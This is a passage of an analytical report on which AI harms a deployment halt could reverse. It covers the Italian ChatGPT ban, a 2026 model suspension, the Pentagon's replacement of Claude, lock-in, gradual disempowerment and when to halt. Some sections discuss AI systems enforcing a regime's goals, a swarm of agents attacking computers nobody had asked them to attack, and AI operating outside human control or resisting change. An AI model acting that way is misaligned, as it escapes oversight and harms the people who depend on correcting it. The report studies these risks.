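The researchers may disagree partly because they measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone did any productive work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much work they did. A beginner could work on as many days as before but finish less each day. But Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results were similar when they counted actions, so this can't fully explain the disagreement. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and used different cutoffs to separate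 beginners from experienced users.

Researchers even disagree about which substitutes Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in Europe. Italians did still have GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, and an Italian programmer opened a site, PizzaGPT, that gave access to OpenAI's model through a route the ban did not cover. The studies therefore measured the loss of the most convenient AI tool, and probably understate what a complete deployment halt would have done even in 2023.

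Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that, during the ban, share returns were about 9% lower for the listed Italian companies most exposed to generative AI than for those least exposed. Lost work cannot explain a gap that large, because a company whose output fell by 6.4% for four weeks would lose only about 0.5% of a year's output. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that other countries would copy it. Italy also has a small number of listed companies, so events at a few of them could have affected the result.

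ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began. People mostly copied questions and answers in and out of it by hand, and few employers had reorganised any work around it. By 2026 some users relied on AI much more. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an American official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government computers. That is one person's impression, but if it is even roughly right for some jobs, losing AI would now reduce those workers' output by far more than 6.4%. The Italian studies are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the disruption. Their evidence of quick recovery applies mainly to people who have only recently added AI to work they already knew how to do.

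### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, the U.S. government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

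The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

Customers had used the new models for only three days, and Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available. Switching to one of these could be very easy. When LLM Gateway, which resells access to many companies' models, withdrew Fable 5 from its service over a usage-policy matter, it told customers they could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8 without changing the rest of their requests.

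Security teams complained the most. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. Some companies may also have lost tools they didn't know relied on Fable. IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) warns that five or six of a company's software suppliers may all use the same model, so one suspension affects them all. These reactions and warnings don't show how many customers switched or how much work they lost.

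When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked more harmless requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints from programmers and biologists. By August, Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's products, far less than Opus 4.8, according to payment data from 70,000 companies reported in Gizmodo's *Business Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*. Fable 5's higher price is a likely reason, so the figure doesn't show that the suspension drove customers away. But it suggests that most businesses could manage without the strongest model as long as they had the second strongest.

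### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The U.S. military had built Claude into working systems and was given longer than most federal agencies to remove it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to remove technology already built into military platforms.

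Trump gave the order on a Friday, and by Monday the State Department was moving its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). GPT-4.1 was an older model, and The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls it outdated.

In March, by contrast, the Pentagon's head of AI said it would take more than a month just to start replacing Claude in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 10 September the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. That was a little over seven months after the order and more than a month after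 the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He also said the change had "been great" and that soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He was defending his own department's decision during a lawsuit, so his praise is weak evidence that the change did no harm.

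The Pentagon, which is very well funded, took seven months to replace one AI supplier with others. Some of that time probably went on security approval, which most companies would not need. But a deployment halt would leave no other model to switch to, and intelligence analysts would have to read and sort the material themselves. If the Pentagon no longer had enough analysts, it would have to recruit and train more.

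### Firms and agencies that reversed automation

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. By late August it had apologised and withdrawn the cuts. The staff's union said calls had been increasing and the bank had offered overtime and asked team leaders to answer the phones. The reversal took about a month, mainly because the staff had hardly had time to leave.

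The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its head, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again through a small trial, but kept the assistant for most enquiries. Because this reversal was only partial, it doesn't show how long Klarna would need to recruit enough people to do the work of all 700 agents.

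Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, shows that repairing the harm from an automated system can take much more time and money than stopping it. From 2015, a program compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with averages calculated from their tax records, and sent out debt notices with little human checking. Many of the debts did not exist. The government stopped relying on the averages alone in November 2019, and later refunded more than A$700 million to several hundred thousand people. A royal commission was still investigating the scheme in 2023.

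Companies rarely publish what a reversal costs them, and those that rehire have little reason to announce it. These examples therefore show that reversal is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

### What makes dependence last

Dismissing staff is the most obvious way to turn reliance into dependence. Suppose an office needs 100 people to handle 1,000 insurance claims a day. It adopts AI, dismisses some of its staff and then loses the AI overnight. It can hire ten fully trained people a month, and once it has 100 again, it hires ten more to clear the backlog.

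| Staff kept while using AI | Months until the office has 100 people | Backlog by then | Further months to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 6,000 claims | 3 |
| 60 | 4 | 20,000 claims | 10 |
| 30 | 7 | 56,000 claims | 28 |

Keeping 60 people instead of 30 reduces the backlog by almost two-thirds, because the shortage is smaller and shorter. Claimants would still wait longer than normal for over a year after the AI stopped. The real figures could easily be worse, because new recruits need training and, in a general halt, every insurer would be looking for the same people. Commonwealth Bank didn't face that competition when it took back its 45 workers.

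Delta Air Lines had a similar problem in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the changes. An organisation can face days or months of accumulated work even when the cause of a failure is gone within hours.

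Organisations also forget procedures. After a cyberattack in 2019 shut down computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, some of its plants went back to running production by hand, with help from retired workers who still remembered how. A company whose experienced staff had all left would have to relearn the method, as the U.S. weapons agency did with Fogbank. Keeping a few experts might not be enough, because perhaps none of them ever knew the whole process.

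Code is a harder case because it can keep running when nobody understands it. In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur described a team that took over another team's compiler, a program that translates code for a computer. Although the new team had the full source code, the documentation and advice from the original programmers, it proposed additions that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this immediately. Naur concluded that a program depends on an understanding that its makers cannot fully write down.

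If an AI system wrote a program, perhaps nobody ever understood how it works. During a deployment halt, the code would keep working until someone needed to change it, for example because of a new tax rule or a security flaw. Programmers would then have to study it or rewrite it. They could prevent much of the problem by reviewing AI-written code closely as it arrives, but that takes up some of the time that AI saves.

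Contracts can make it expensive to return to human work even when enough people are available. A translation agency that has promised delivery within an hour, at a price that only AI makes possible, would lose money on every order if people did the work. It would need its customers' agreement to change the terms. A law imposing a halt could release companies from such promises, but it couldn't make customers pay the prices they paid before AI.

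Relying on one supplier is the easiest kind of dependence to reduce. Since January 2025 the European Union has required banks and insurers to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. A British bank that uses Claude can keep ChatGPT in reserve in case Claude fails, but the U.S. government could cut off both. After the June suspension, Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported growing concern in the British parliament about reliance on American technology. In a worldwide deployment halt, a second supplier would not help, and organisations would have to work without AI.

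### How to test for dependence

Managers can find out how much their organisation depends on AI by switching it off for a while and seeing what happens. Netflix has long done something similar with its own servers, using a program that shuts some of them down at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

1. List every task that uses AI, including AI inside software bought from other companies.
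2. Decide how much delay each task can stand. British regulators have required large banks and insurers to set limits of this kind for their important services since 2022.
3. Switch the AI off for one working day and later for a week. Use real work, start with tasks where mistakes are easy to correct, and keep someone ready to switch it back on.
4. Measure how much work people finish, how many mistakes they make and how fast unfinished work builds up.
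5. Repeat the drill without the two or three people everyone turned to for help.
6. Fix what failed and test again after six months, since staff and software will have changed.

The most useful result is f, the fraction of normal work that people can do without AI. The backlog grows by 1 − f days' work each working day, so an office that can tolerate a backlog of B days' work reaches its limit after B/(1 − f) working days. If the limit is five days' work and people can do 30% of the normal amount, the office has about seven working days. If they can do 80%, it has 25. To stay within the limit for a six-month halt, or about 130 working days, the office would have to do about 96% of its normal work from the start or rebuild its capacity during the halt.

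Failure can take less obvious forms than a pile of unfinished work.

| What happens in the drill | What is probably missing |
|---|---|
| Unfinished work is still growing at the same rate after a week | Enough staff |
| Everyone waits for the same one or two people | Written procedures and trained deputies |
| Programmers can run the code but are afraid to change it | Understanding of the code |
| Work is on time, but mistakes turn up weeks later | Practice at checking |
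| Output hardly falls, and staff turn out to have used chatbots on their own phones | A valid test |

The last of these is a serious risk, because Italians quickly found ways round their country's ban. Staff may also put off difficult cases until the AI returns, so the type of work they did is worth checking as well as the amount.

A drill in one organisation can make a general halt look easier than it would be, because its suppliers and customers still have AI and it can hire temporary workers. It can also make a halt look harder, because people who expect the AI back tomorrow have no reason to relearn old methods or drop unnecessary work. In a long halt they would do both. A week-long drill reduces the second error, and a joint drill by several companies that depend on one another could reduce the first.

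| Harm, after a deployment halt | Class | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower output where staff and procedures are still in place | Fades without help, perhaps within weeks | Moderate for 2023, from one partial ban; weak for the deeper use of AI in 2026 |
| Too few staff, and the backlog that results | Fades without help where trained people are available to hire; otherwise lasts until repaired | Weak, from a few reversals at single companies and simple arithmetic |
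| Lost manual procedures | Lasts until repaired, by writing them again and practising them | Moderate, from failures of other technology |
| AI-written code that nobody understands | Lasts until repaired, by studying or rewriting it | Weak, mostly by analogy with older software |
| Payments and services delayed during the disruption | Lasts until repaired, where late delivery or compensation restores what people lost | Moderate, from other failures of automation |
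| Deaths caused by the failure of an essential service | Cannot be repaired | Strong that they would be permanent; weak on how many to expect |

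## Entrenched power and loss of control

Some harms last because someone gains from them and has the power to keep things as they are. An insurer that has dismissed too many claims handlers wants them back, but a government that uses AI to watch its opponents is unlikely to stop voluntarily, and a company will defend laws that its lobbyists helped to write. In the most extreme case, AI systems themselves would resist change. People can repair such a harm only if those who want it gone are stronger than those who want to keep it, so an election or a coup can change whether the harm can be repaired.

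### How AI could preserve an institution's goals

Rulers who wanted their laws to last for ever have failed because they died, their successors wanted different laws, or their officials didn't apply the laws faithfully. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, could remove these obstacles. It concludes that an institution run by AGI and backed by enough economic and military power could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

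Lock-in usually means a state of affairs that later generations cannot practically change. Finnveden and colleagues instead say that a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run future falls sharply. The feature may still change, but only within the narrower range of outcomes that remain likely.

The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and gives it authority over robot soldiers and police. It stores copies of the weights in several places, so no single disaster can destroy them all. The working systems may drift from their original goals as they learn, so the first version is regularly reloaded to check them,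 much as American judges might ask the framers what they had meant if they were still alive.

The argument rests on six premises, and only some of them hold for present systems.

| Premise | Today | During a deployment halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work of governing and policing | Only in part, and people still do most of it | Fails |
| People can store a complex goal indefinitely without loss | True, since exact copies of weights are easy to make | Still true |
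| Developers can make an AI pursue exactly the goal they choose | Not reliably | Makes no difference while nothing runs |
| An original copy can detect drift in later ones | Only crudely, when one model monitors another | Fails |
| The institution can defeat rebels and foreign rivals | True of some states against rebels, but no state dominates the world | Weaker, but human soldiers and police remain |
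| Someone powerful wants lock-in | True throughout history | Still true |

The third premise is the most doubtful. Developers cannot yet prevent incidents like the one in which a swarm of agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. But if this premise was still false when AI became powerful enough to run a state, that state could pursue goals nobody had chosen, which might be worse.

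A deployment halt would remove the AI systems that sustain this kind of lock-in, and the constitution would again depend on people, who disagree and eventually die. But the institution's owners control the off switch and have strong reasons not to use it, so the halt would have to come before they could defend those systems against everyone else.

### From ten years to for ever

Rulers would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years but uses that time to develop the means to keep it for another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

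Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If pₙ is the risk in the nth period, the chance of surviving the first n periods is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With a risk of 20% in every period, the government has an 11% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk starts at 20% and halves each period, the government has about a 65% chance of never falling. That condition is very demanding, because by the fifth period, which would last 160 years, the annual risk would have to fall from about 2% to about 0.008%.

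A halt in the first decade could therefore achieve far more than one in the third period. If the government needed more capable AI to extend its power further, even a training pause would prevent that, though it would keep the power it already had.

MacAskill adds other possible causes of lasting control, including rulers who live much longer, future beings designed to approve of the regime, and the settlement of space by whoever gets there first. All of them need technology that does not exist. He estimates, from personal judgement rather than calculation, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

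### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people's work.

A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to apply its laws, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A state that used AI systems as police and officials, and was funded by taxes on automated companies, would lose little by ignoring its citizens. They might still vote, but the government would risk less by disregarding the result.

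Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI would follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, and that losses of influence would reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing the law, and the new law can increase its profits. They conclude that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, perhaps even over the resources they need to stay alive.

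The first part of this argument describes the present. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, so states still depend heavily on people who work. The later parts apply only if AI can replace most workers, soldiers and officials at lower cost.

A deployment halt would be an unusually effective remedy if people could still impose one. The state would immediately need clerks and soldiers again, who would regain their bargaining power along with their jobs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A halt is one such way, so people who can still order one are not yet permanently disempowered.

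Competition makes a halt harder to order. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps because countries and companies that adopt them may fall behind those that do not. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than using AI that no institution would rationally pay for it. A worldwide deployment halt would remove this threshold because there would be no cheaper AI to compete with. A halt in one country would leave it in place because that country's companies would still face foreign rivals that used AI.

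### Wealth, laws and records won with AI

A deployment halt would destroy some of the wealth AI has created, because the value of an AI company's shares depends on future sales. Owners who had already sold shares and bought land or other businesses would keep what they bought. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses companies run by AI systems but owned by people, points out that governments can tax and redistribute these companies' assets, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. The concentration of wealth is therefore repairable in principle, but rich owners can spend part of their money opposing the tax. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on American elections.

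Even confiscation may not remove a family's advantage for long. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson studied white Southern families after the American Civil War, when abolition wiped out slaveholders' wealth in enslaved people. By 1900 the slaveholders' sons had almost caught up with the sons of families that had been equally rich before the war but had lost less. The grandsons had caught up completely by 1940, possibly helped by marriages into other elite families.

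Laws stay in force until someone repeals them, and even temporary ones can last a long time. The U.S. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks and set several of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but kept renewing some of them until March 2020. Repeal may also come too late to change much, because people build on what a law has settled. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of the British Gauge Act of 1846, which ended a dispute between railway companies over the distance between the rails. Repealing the Act now would not change that distance, because the tracks and trains already exist.

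Jedlička also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to form among investors, employees and suppliers whose income depends on AI. The bloc would oppose a halt before it began and campaign to end it once it was in place. It could form without any new technology if enough people had something to lose from a halt.

Surveillance records would survive a halt more completely than any other part of the power gained through AI. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how AI can recognise faces in video on a previously impossible scale and infer facts about people's mental health from their posts. A deployment halt that covered these systems would stop them from producing new entries, but existing records, such as a list of everyone who attended a protest, are ordinary files that police can read without AI.

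Records can also pass to someone worse than the people who collected them. When the Afghan government fell in August 2021, the Taliban gained control of systems that foreign governments had helped to build, which held fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 that the Taliban could use this data against perceived opponents. Fingerprints still identify people years later, when their addresses and phone numbers have gone out of date. Destroying every copy of the records before anyone acts on them would remove the danger completely, but the people in the files usually cannot check whether that has happened.

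### When systems or owners do not comply

A halt works only if the people who run AI systems obey it and the systems then stop. Those people may not obey. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A government that believed AI was keeping it in power would have a similar reason to leave an agreement on AI.

Loss of control means that at least one AI system operates outside anyone's control. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that regaining control could be expensive or impossible, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, with some calling it implausible. Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to plan for it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term appears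 in California's law on advanced AI, the European Union's code of practice and several companies' safety policies.

Even ordinary software can be hard to remove once it is running on other people's machines. Conficker, which spread to millions of Windows computers from November 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands a decade later, although its makers seem to have abandoned it. A capable AI system might be able to plan and adapt, which Conficker could not, but the largest AI models need so much memory that they can run in far fewer places.

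Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, considered three last resorts against an AI that humans can no longer control: building another AI to hunt it, shutting down parts of the global internet, and setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to disable electronics. All three could fail and could themselves do enormous damage.

A halt is therefore much more useful for preventing loss of control than for ending it. A training pause keeps developers from building the more capable systems that would be hardest to stop, and a deployment halt works while existing systems can still be shut down. Other precautions have to be in place before control is lost. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better security for model weights and stronger safety practices at developers.

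Human extinction is the extreme case of a lasting harm, since nobody would be left to repair anything. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if other mammals survived, some species would eventually build a civilisation. He gives roughly even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. In either case, extinction would mainly change who lives here, which affects how bad it would be for the universe, but a successor species would not bring back the people who had died.

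### Why entrenched power might still decay

History is the best evidence against permanent lock-in. Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that old empires were about as likely to fall in a given year as young ones, which implies a half-life of roughly 150 years. In 2015 Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found that publicly traded North American companies had a half-life of about ten years, also regardless of age. Companies disappeared most often through mergers and takeovers, so many owners kept their wealth.

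These figures are strong evidence against any regime lasting for ever, but only a weak reason to wait for one to end. An empire that decayed at the average rate would have a 91% chance of surviving the next twenty years. Power that decays this slowly exceeds the limit for a fading harm, so it still needs repair.

MacAskill replies that past instability need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. He argues that regimes fell because of deaths, rebellions, mistakes, new inventions and foreign rivals, and that advanced AI could help rulers prevent all of these. His reply holds only if AI actually helps rulers in this way, and rebels and rivals may have AI too.

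Competition is the weak point in the argument that power could become permanently entrenched. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century could lock in the long-term future, calls his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) accepts that competition between societies could keep producing change even after ageing and natural disasters had stopped doing so. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common, without a ruler having to choose them. A halt would have to overcome a ruler's refusal in the first process and competitors' inability to agree on it in the second.

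Jedlička makes a similar objection to gradual disempowerment. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that would worsen disempowerment but leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that would counteract it. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI in different ways, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. Both points are sound, and a country that had kept human officials could help others recover. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and of later machine-breakers were often short-lived.

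Forecasts about millions of years deserve little confidence in either direction, so they should carry little weight in a decision about a halt. In a study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that experts' political predictions about five years ahead were close to chance. The case for acting early can rest on the next few decades, when AI could make existing governments and companies harder to remove.

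### How lesser harms could combine

Bales explores how AI might cause a catastrophe without a dictator or a runaway machine, through a polycrisis in which several harms make one another worse. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues unlimited goals. He then claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their combined effect will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and that it could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

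The second claim matters most for a halt. Bales gives four ways AI's harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with its other problems. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Rich people who can protect themselves have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

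Ending one harm may not be enough once several harms together have weakened the institution that handles them. Suppose an agency can handle 100 incidents a month, and three kinds of AI misuse each cause 40. The agency could manage any two, but all three add 20 cases a month to its backlog. After a year, exhausted staff resign and the agency can handle only 70. Stopping one kind of misuse at the start would have prevented the backlog, but stopping one now leaves 80 incidents a month, so the backlog keeps growing. The agency would need a halt that covered at least two of the three kinds, or enough new staff.

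Bales describes three routes from such a decline to catastrophe. A few people or states could gain extreme power, competing AI systems could end up making most decisions with nobody in charge, or AI systems could take over a society too weak to stop them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which smaller disruptions wear down resilience until one critical event triggers catastrophe. Reversing that event would not fix the weakness that made it so destructive. A full deployment halt would stop many of the harms at once, but people would still have to rebuild institutions, regain trust and deal with any weapons AI had helped design.

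Bales calls his routes to catastrophe speculative and claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, much as engineers study how a space mission might fail. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, but acknowledges that harms can also offset each other, for example when a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other damage. Nobody has measured whether harms more often worsen or offset each other.

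| Harm or danger, after a deployment halt | Class | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of a regime's goals by AI | Ends with the source if the owners comply; otherwise cannot be repaired | Weak, because it needs AI that does not yet exist |
| People's loss of influence as AI replaces their work | Fades without help if people can still impose a halt; otherwise cannot be repaired | Weak, from theory and historical analogy |
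| Concentrated wealth won with AI | Lasts until repaired, by taxation | Moderate, from the history of other fortunes |
| Laws passed under the influence of AI companies | Lasts until repaired, by repeal | Strong that laws outlast their causes; weak on how many there are |
| Surveillance records | Lasts until repaired where the holder will delete them; otherwise cannot be repaired | Strong that records survive; weak on how people will use them |
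| AI systems outside anyone's control | Lasts until repaired if people can contain them; otherwise cannot be repaired | Weak, and experts disagree about the likelihood |
| Several harms that have weakened institutions together | Lasts until repaired, by rebuilding the institutions as well as stopping the harms | Weak, from a speculative model |
| Human extinction | Cannot be repaired | Certain that it would be permanent; disputed how likely it is |

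## Deciding when to halt

Every year without a halt adds another year's worth of harm, and the cost of that addition depends largely on how long it lasts.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose AI use adds u units of some harm each year, and each unit does h of damage per year for as long as it lasts. As in the stock equation, a fraction k of the units disappears each year. Economists also give future damage less weight than present damage, using a discount rate r. At an r of 3%, damage 23 years from now counts half as much as damage today. Adding up the damage that one year's new units do over all later years gives

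uh ∫₀^∞ e^(−(r + k)t) dt = uh/(r + k)

This is the cost of starting a halt one year later. For 100 new units a year, each doing 1 of damage per year, it comes to:

| Half-life of the harm | k per year | Cost of a year's delay, r = 3% | Cost of a year's delay, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 36 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| One year | 0.69 | 138 | 142 |
| Five years | 0.14 | 593 | 673 |
| Twenty years | 0.035 | 1,547 | 2,239 |
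| Infinite | 0 | 3,333 | 10,000 |

At a discount rate of 3%, a permanent harm counts 24 times as much as an initially equal one with a half-life of a year. The choice of rate hardly matters for harms that fade within a year or two, but it can triple the weight of permanent ones. Someone who thinks it wrong to count suffering for less because it comes later will choose a rate near zero, and permanent harms will then outweigh almost everything else.

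The formula also gives the value of a temporary halt. A six-month halt leaves the existing stock of permanent harm unchanged but prevents half a year's additions. Preventing them is worth about 1,667 at a 3% discount rate, even if AI use then resumes at the old rate.

Permanent harm that has already happened is no reason to halt. Suppose a million people's medical files have leaked, and 100 more people's will leak next year without a halt. The million leaked files do the same damage whatever a government decides. Delaying the halt by a year adds 3,333 to the total harm, all of it from the 100 new leaks.

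The inflow u should likewise include only what the halt would prevent. Many makers of abusive images, for example, use downloaded models, which would keep working after a halt to hosted services. If such a halt prevented a tenth of the new images, delaying it would do a tenth as much harm as delaying a halt that prevented them all.

A cheap repair makes delay less expensive. Suppose each unit would last forever if left alone, but someone repairs it after two years at a cost of 5. The damage in those two years plus the repair then comes to about 6.7 per unit instead of 33, and a year's delay costs 665. Harms that last until repaired are therefore less urgent than harms nobody can repair, provided someone will pay for the repair.

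Starting a halt now is better than starting it in a year if the added damage from waiting, summed over all the harms the halt would prevent, exceeds the benefits people would lose in that year. Nobody can calculate this for AI as a whole, because nobody has measured u and h for most of the harms. The formula is more useful for ranking the harms. Pupils who miss a year's learning may carry the gap through a forty-year career, and the total damage, discounted at 3% a year, would be about 23 times that of a single year. Customers misled by a chatbot about a refund may need only a week to sort it out.

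The formula fails near a tipping point because it assumes a constant k. In the earlier example of shared knowledge, delaying the halt by one period could wipe out the entire stock.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Estimating the losses from delay also assumes that people know how harmful AI is. Often they don't, but expect to learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a natural area that nobody could later restore, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They found that a planner who compares only the average gains and losses will develop too much, because this comparison omits the benefit of keeping both choices open until people know more. This benefit is called option value, and it exists even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks.

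Suppose a new use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 3 per period. Nobody could stop using it once they started. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Adopting it now gives an average net benefit of 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 per period, or 0.19 in total, so it looks worth doing.

Waiting is much better if researchers will find out before the second period whether the AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that they find it safe, in which case people gain 1 in the second period, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Without the research, waiting would be worth only 0.09. The difference of 0.54 is the option value.

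Option value favours the choice that people can more easily undo. It supports a halt when AI would do lasting harm and people could easily end the halt, but it supports going ahead when ending the halt would be harder than repairing the harm.

### When waiting teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In the paper's model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, so each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come. When a disaster arrives, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. The paper gives the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm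 learning.

An industry should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain > μλη × L

Suppose an industry would gain 1 a year from adopting a technology that might be disastrous. If the technology is disastrous, a disaster would appear at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the industry would lose 100 if it were stuck with the technology. If the chance of being stuck is 50%, the industry should wait until the probability that the technology is disastrous falls below 20%. Starting from 30%, that takes a little over five years without a disaster. If the chance of being stuck is only 10%, the industry should adopt at once, because it could probably reverse the decision.

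Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best policy is to adopt gradually, starting where a disaster would do least damage. They also find that when potential damage is large, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. More capable AI does more damage in a disaster, while a delay of a few years loses only a small part of its long-lasting and fast-growing benefits. Without regulation, companies adopt too early because they pay for only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry, or a ban in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

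These results depend on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every industry uses the technology or none does. That is plausible for some dangers. For example, evaluators can test whether an AI model will help design a virus before anyone outside the company has access to it. The assumption is much less plausible for the effect of chatbots on a generation of pupils.

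### When use teaches

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover a harm only by using AI. In his model, a government chooses a level of use x, between 0 and 1, for the first of two periods. Use brings a benefit b per unit. With probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage d per unit. If so, the chance that anyone notices before the second period is x, so wider use makes discovery more likely. The second period counts δ times as much as the first.

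The example above had b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. If the government can reverse adoption, it stops all use when it notices harm and otherwise continues. The expected value of full use in the first period is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b = 1.9 − 3.9μ

This is positive as long as μ is below 0.49. Benefit and damage balance when the chance of harm is one in three, but a trial is still worthwhile when harm is somewhat more likely than that, because the government can act on what it learns. Partial use is never best here, since the value rises steadily with x once there is enough use to learn from.

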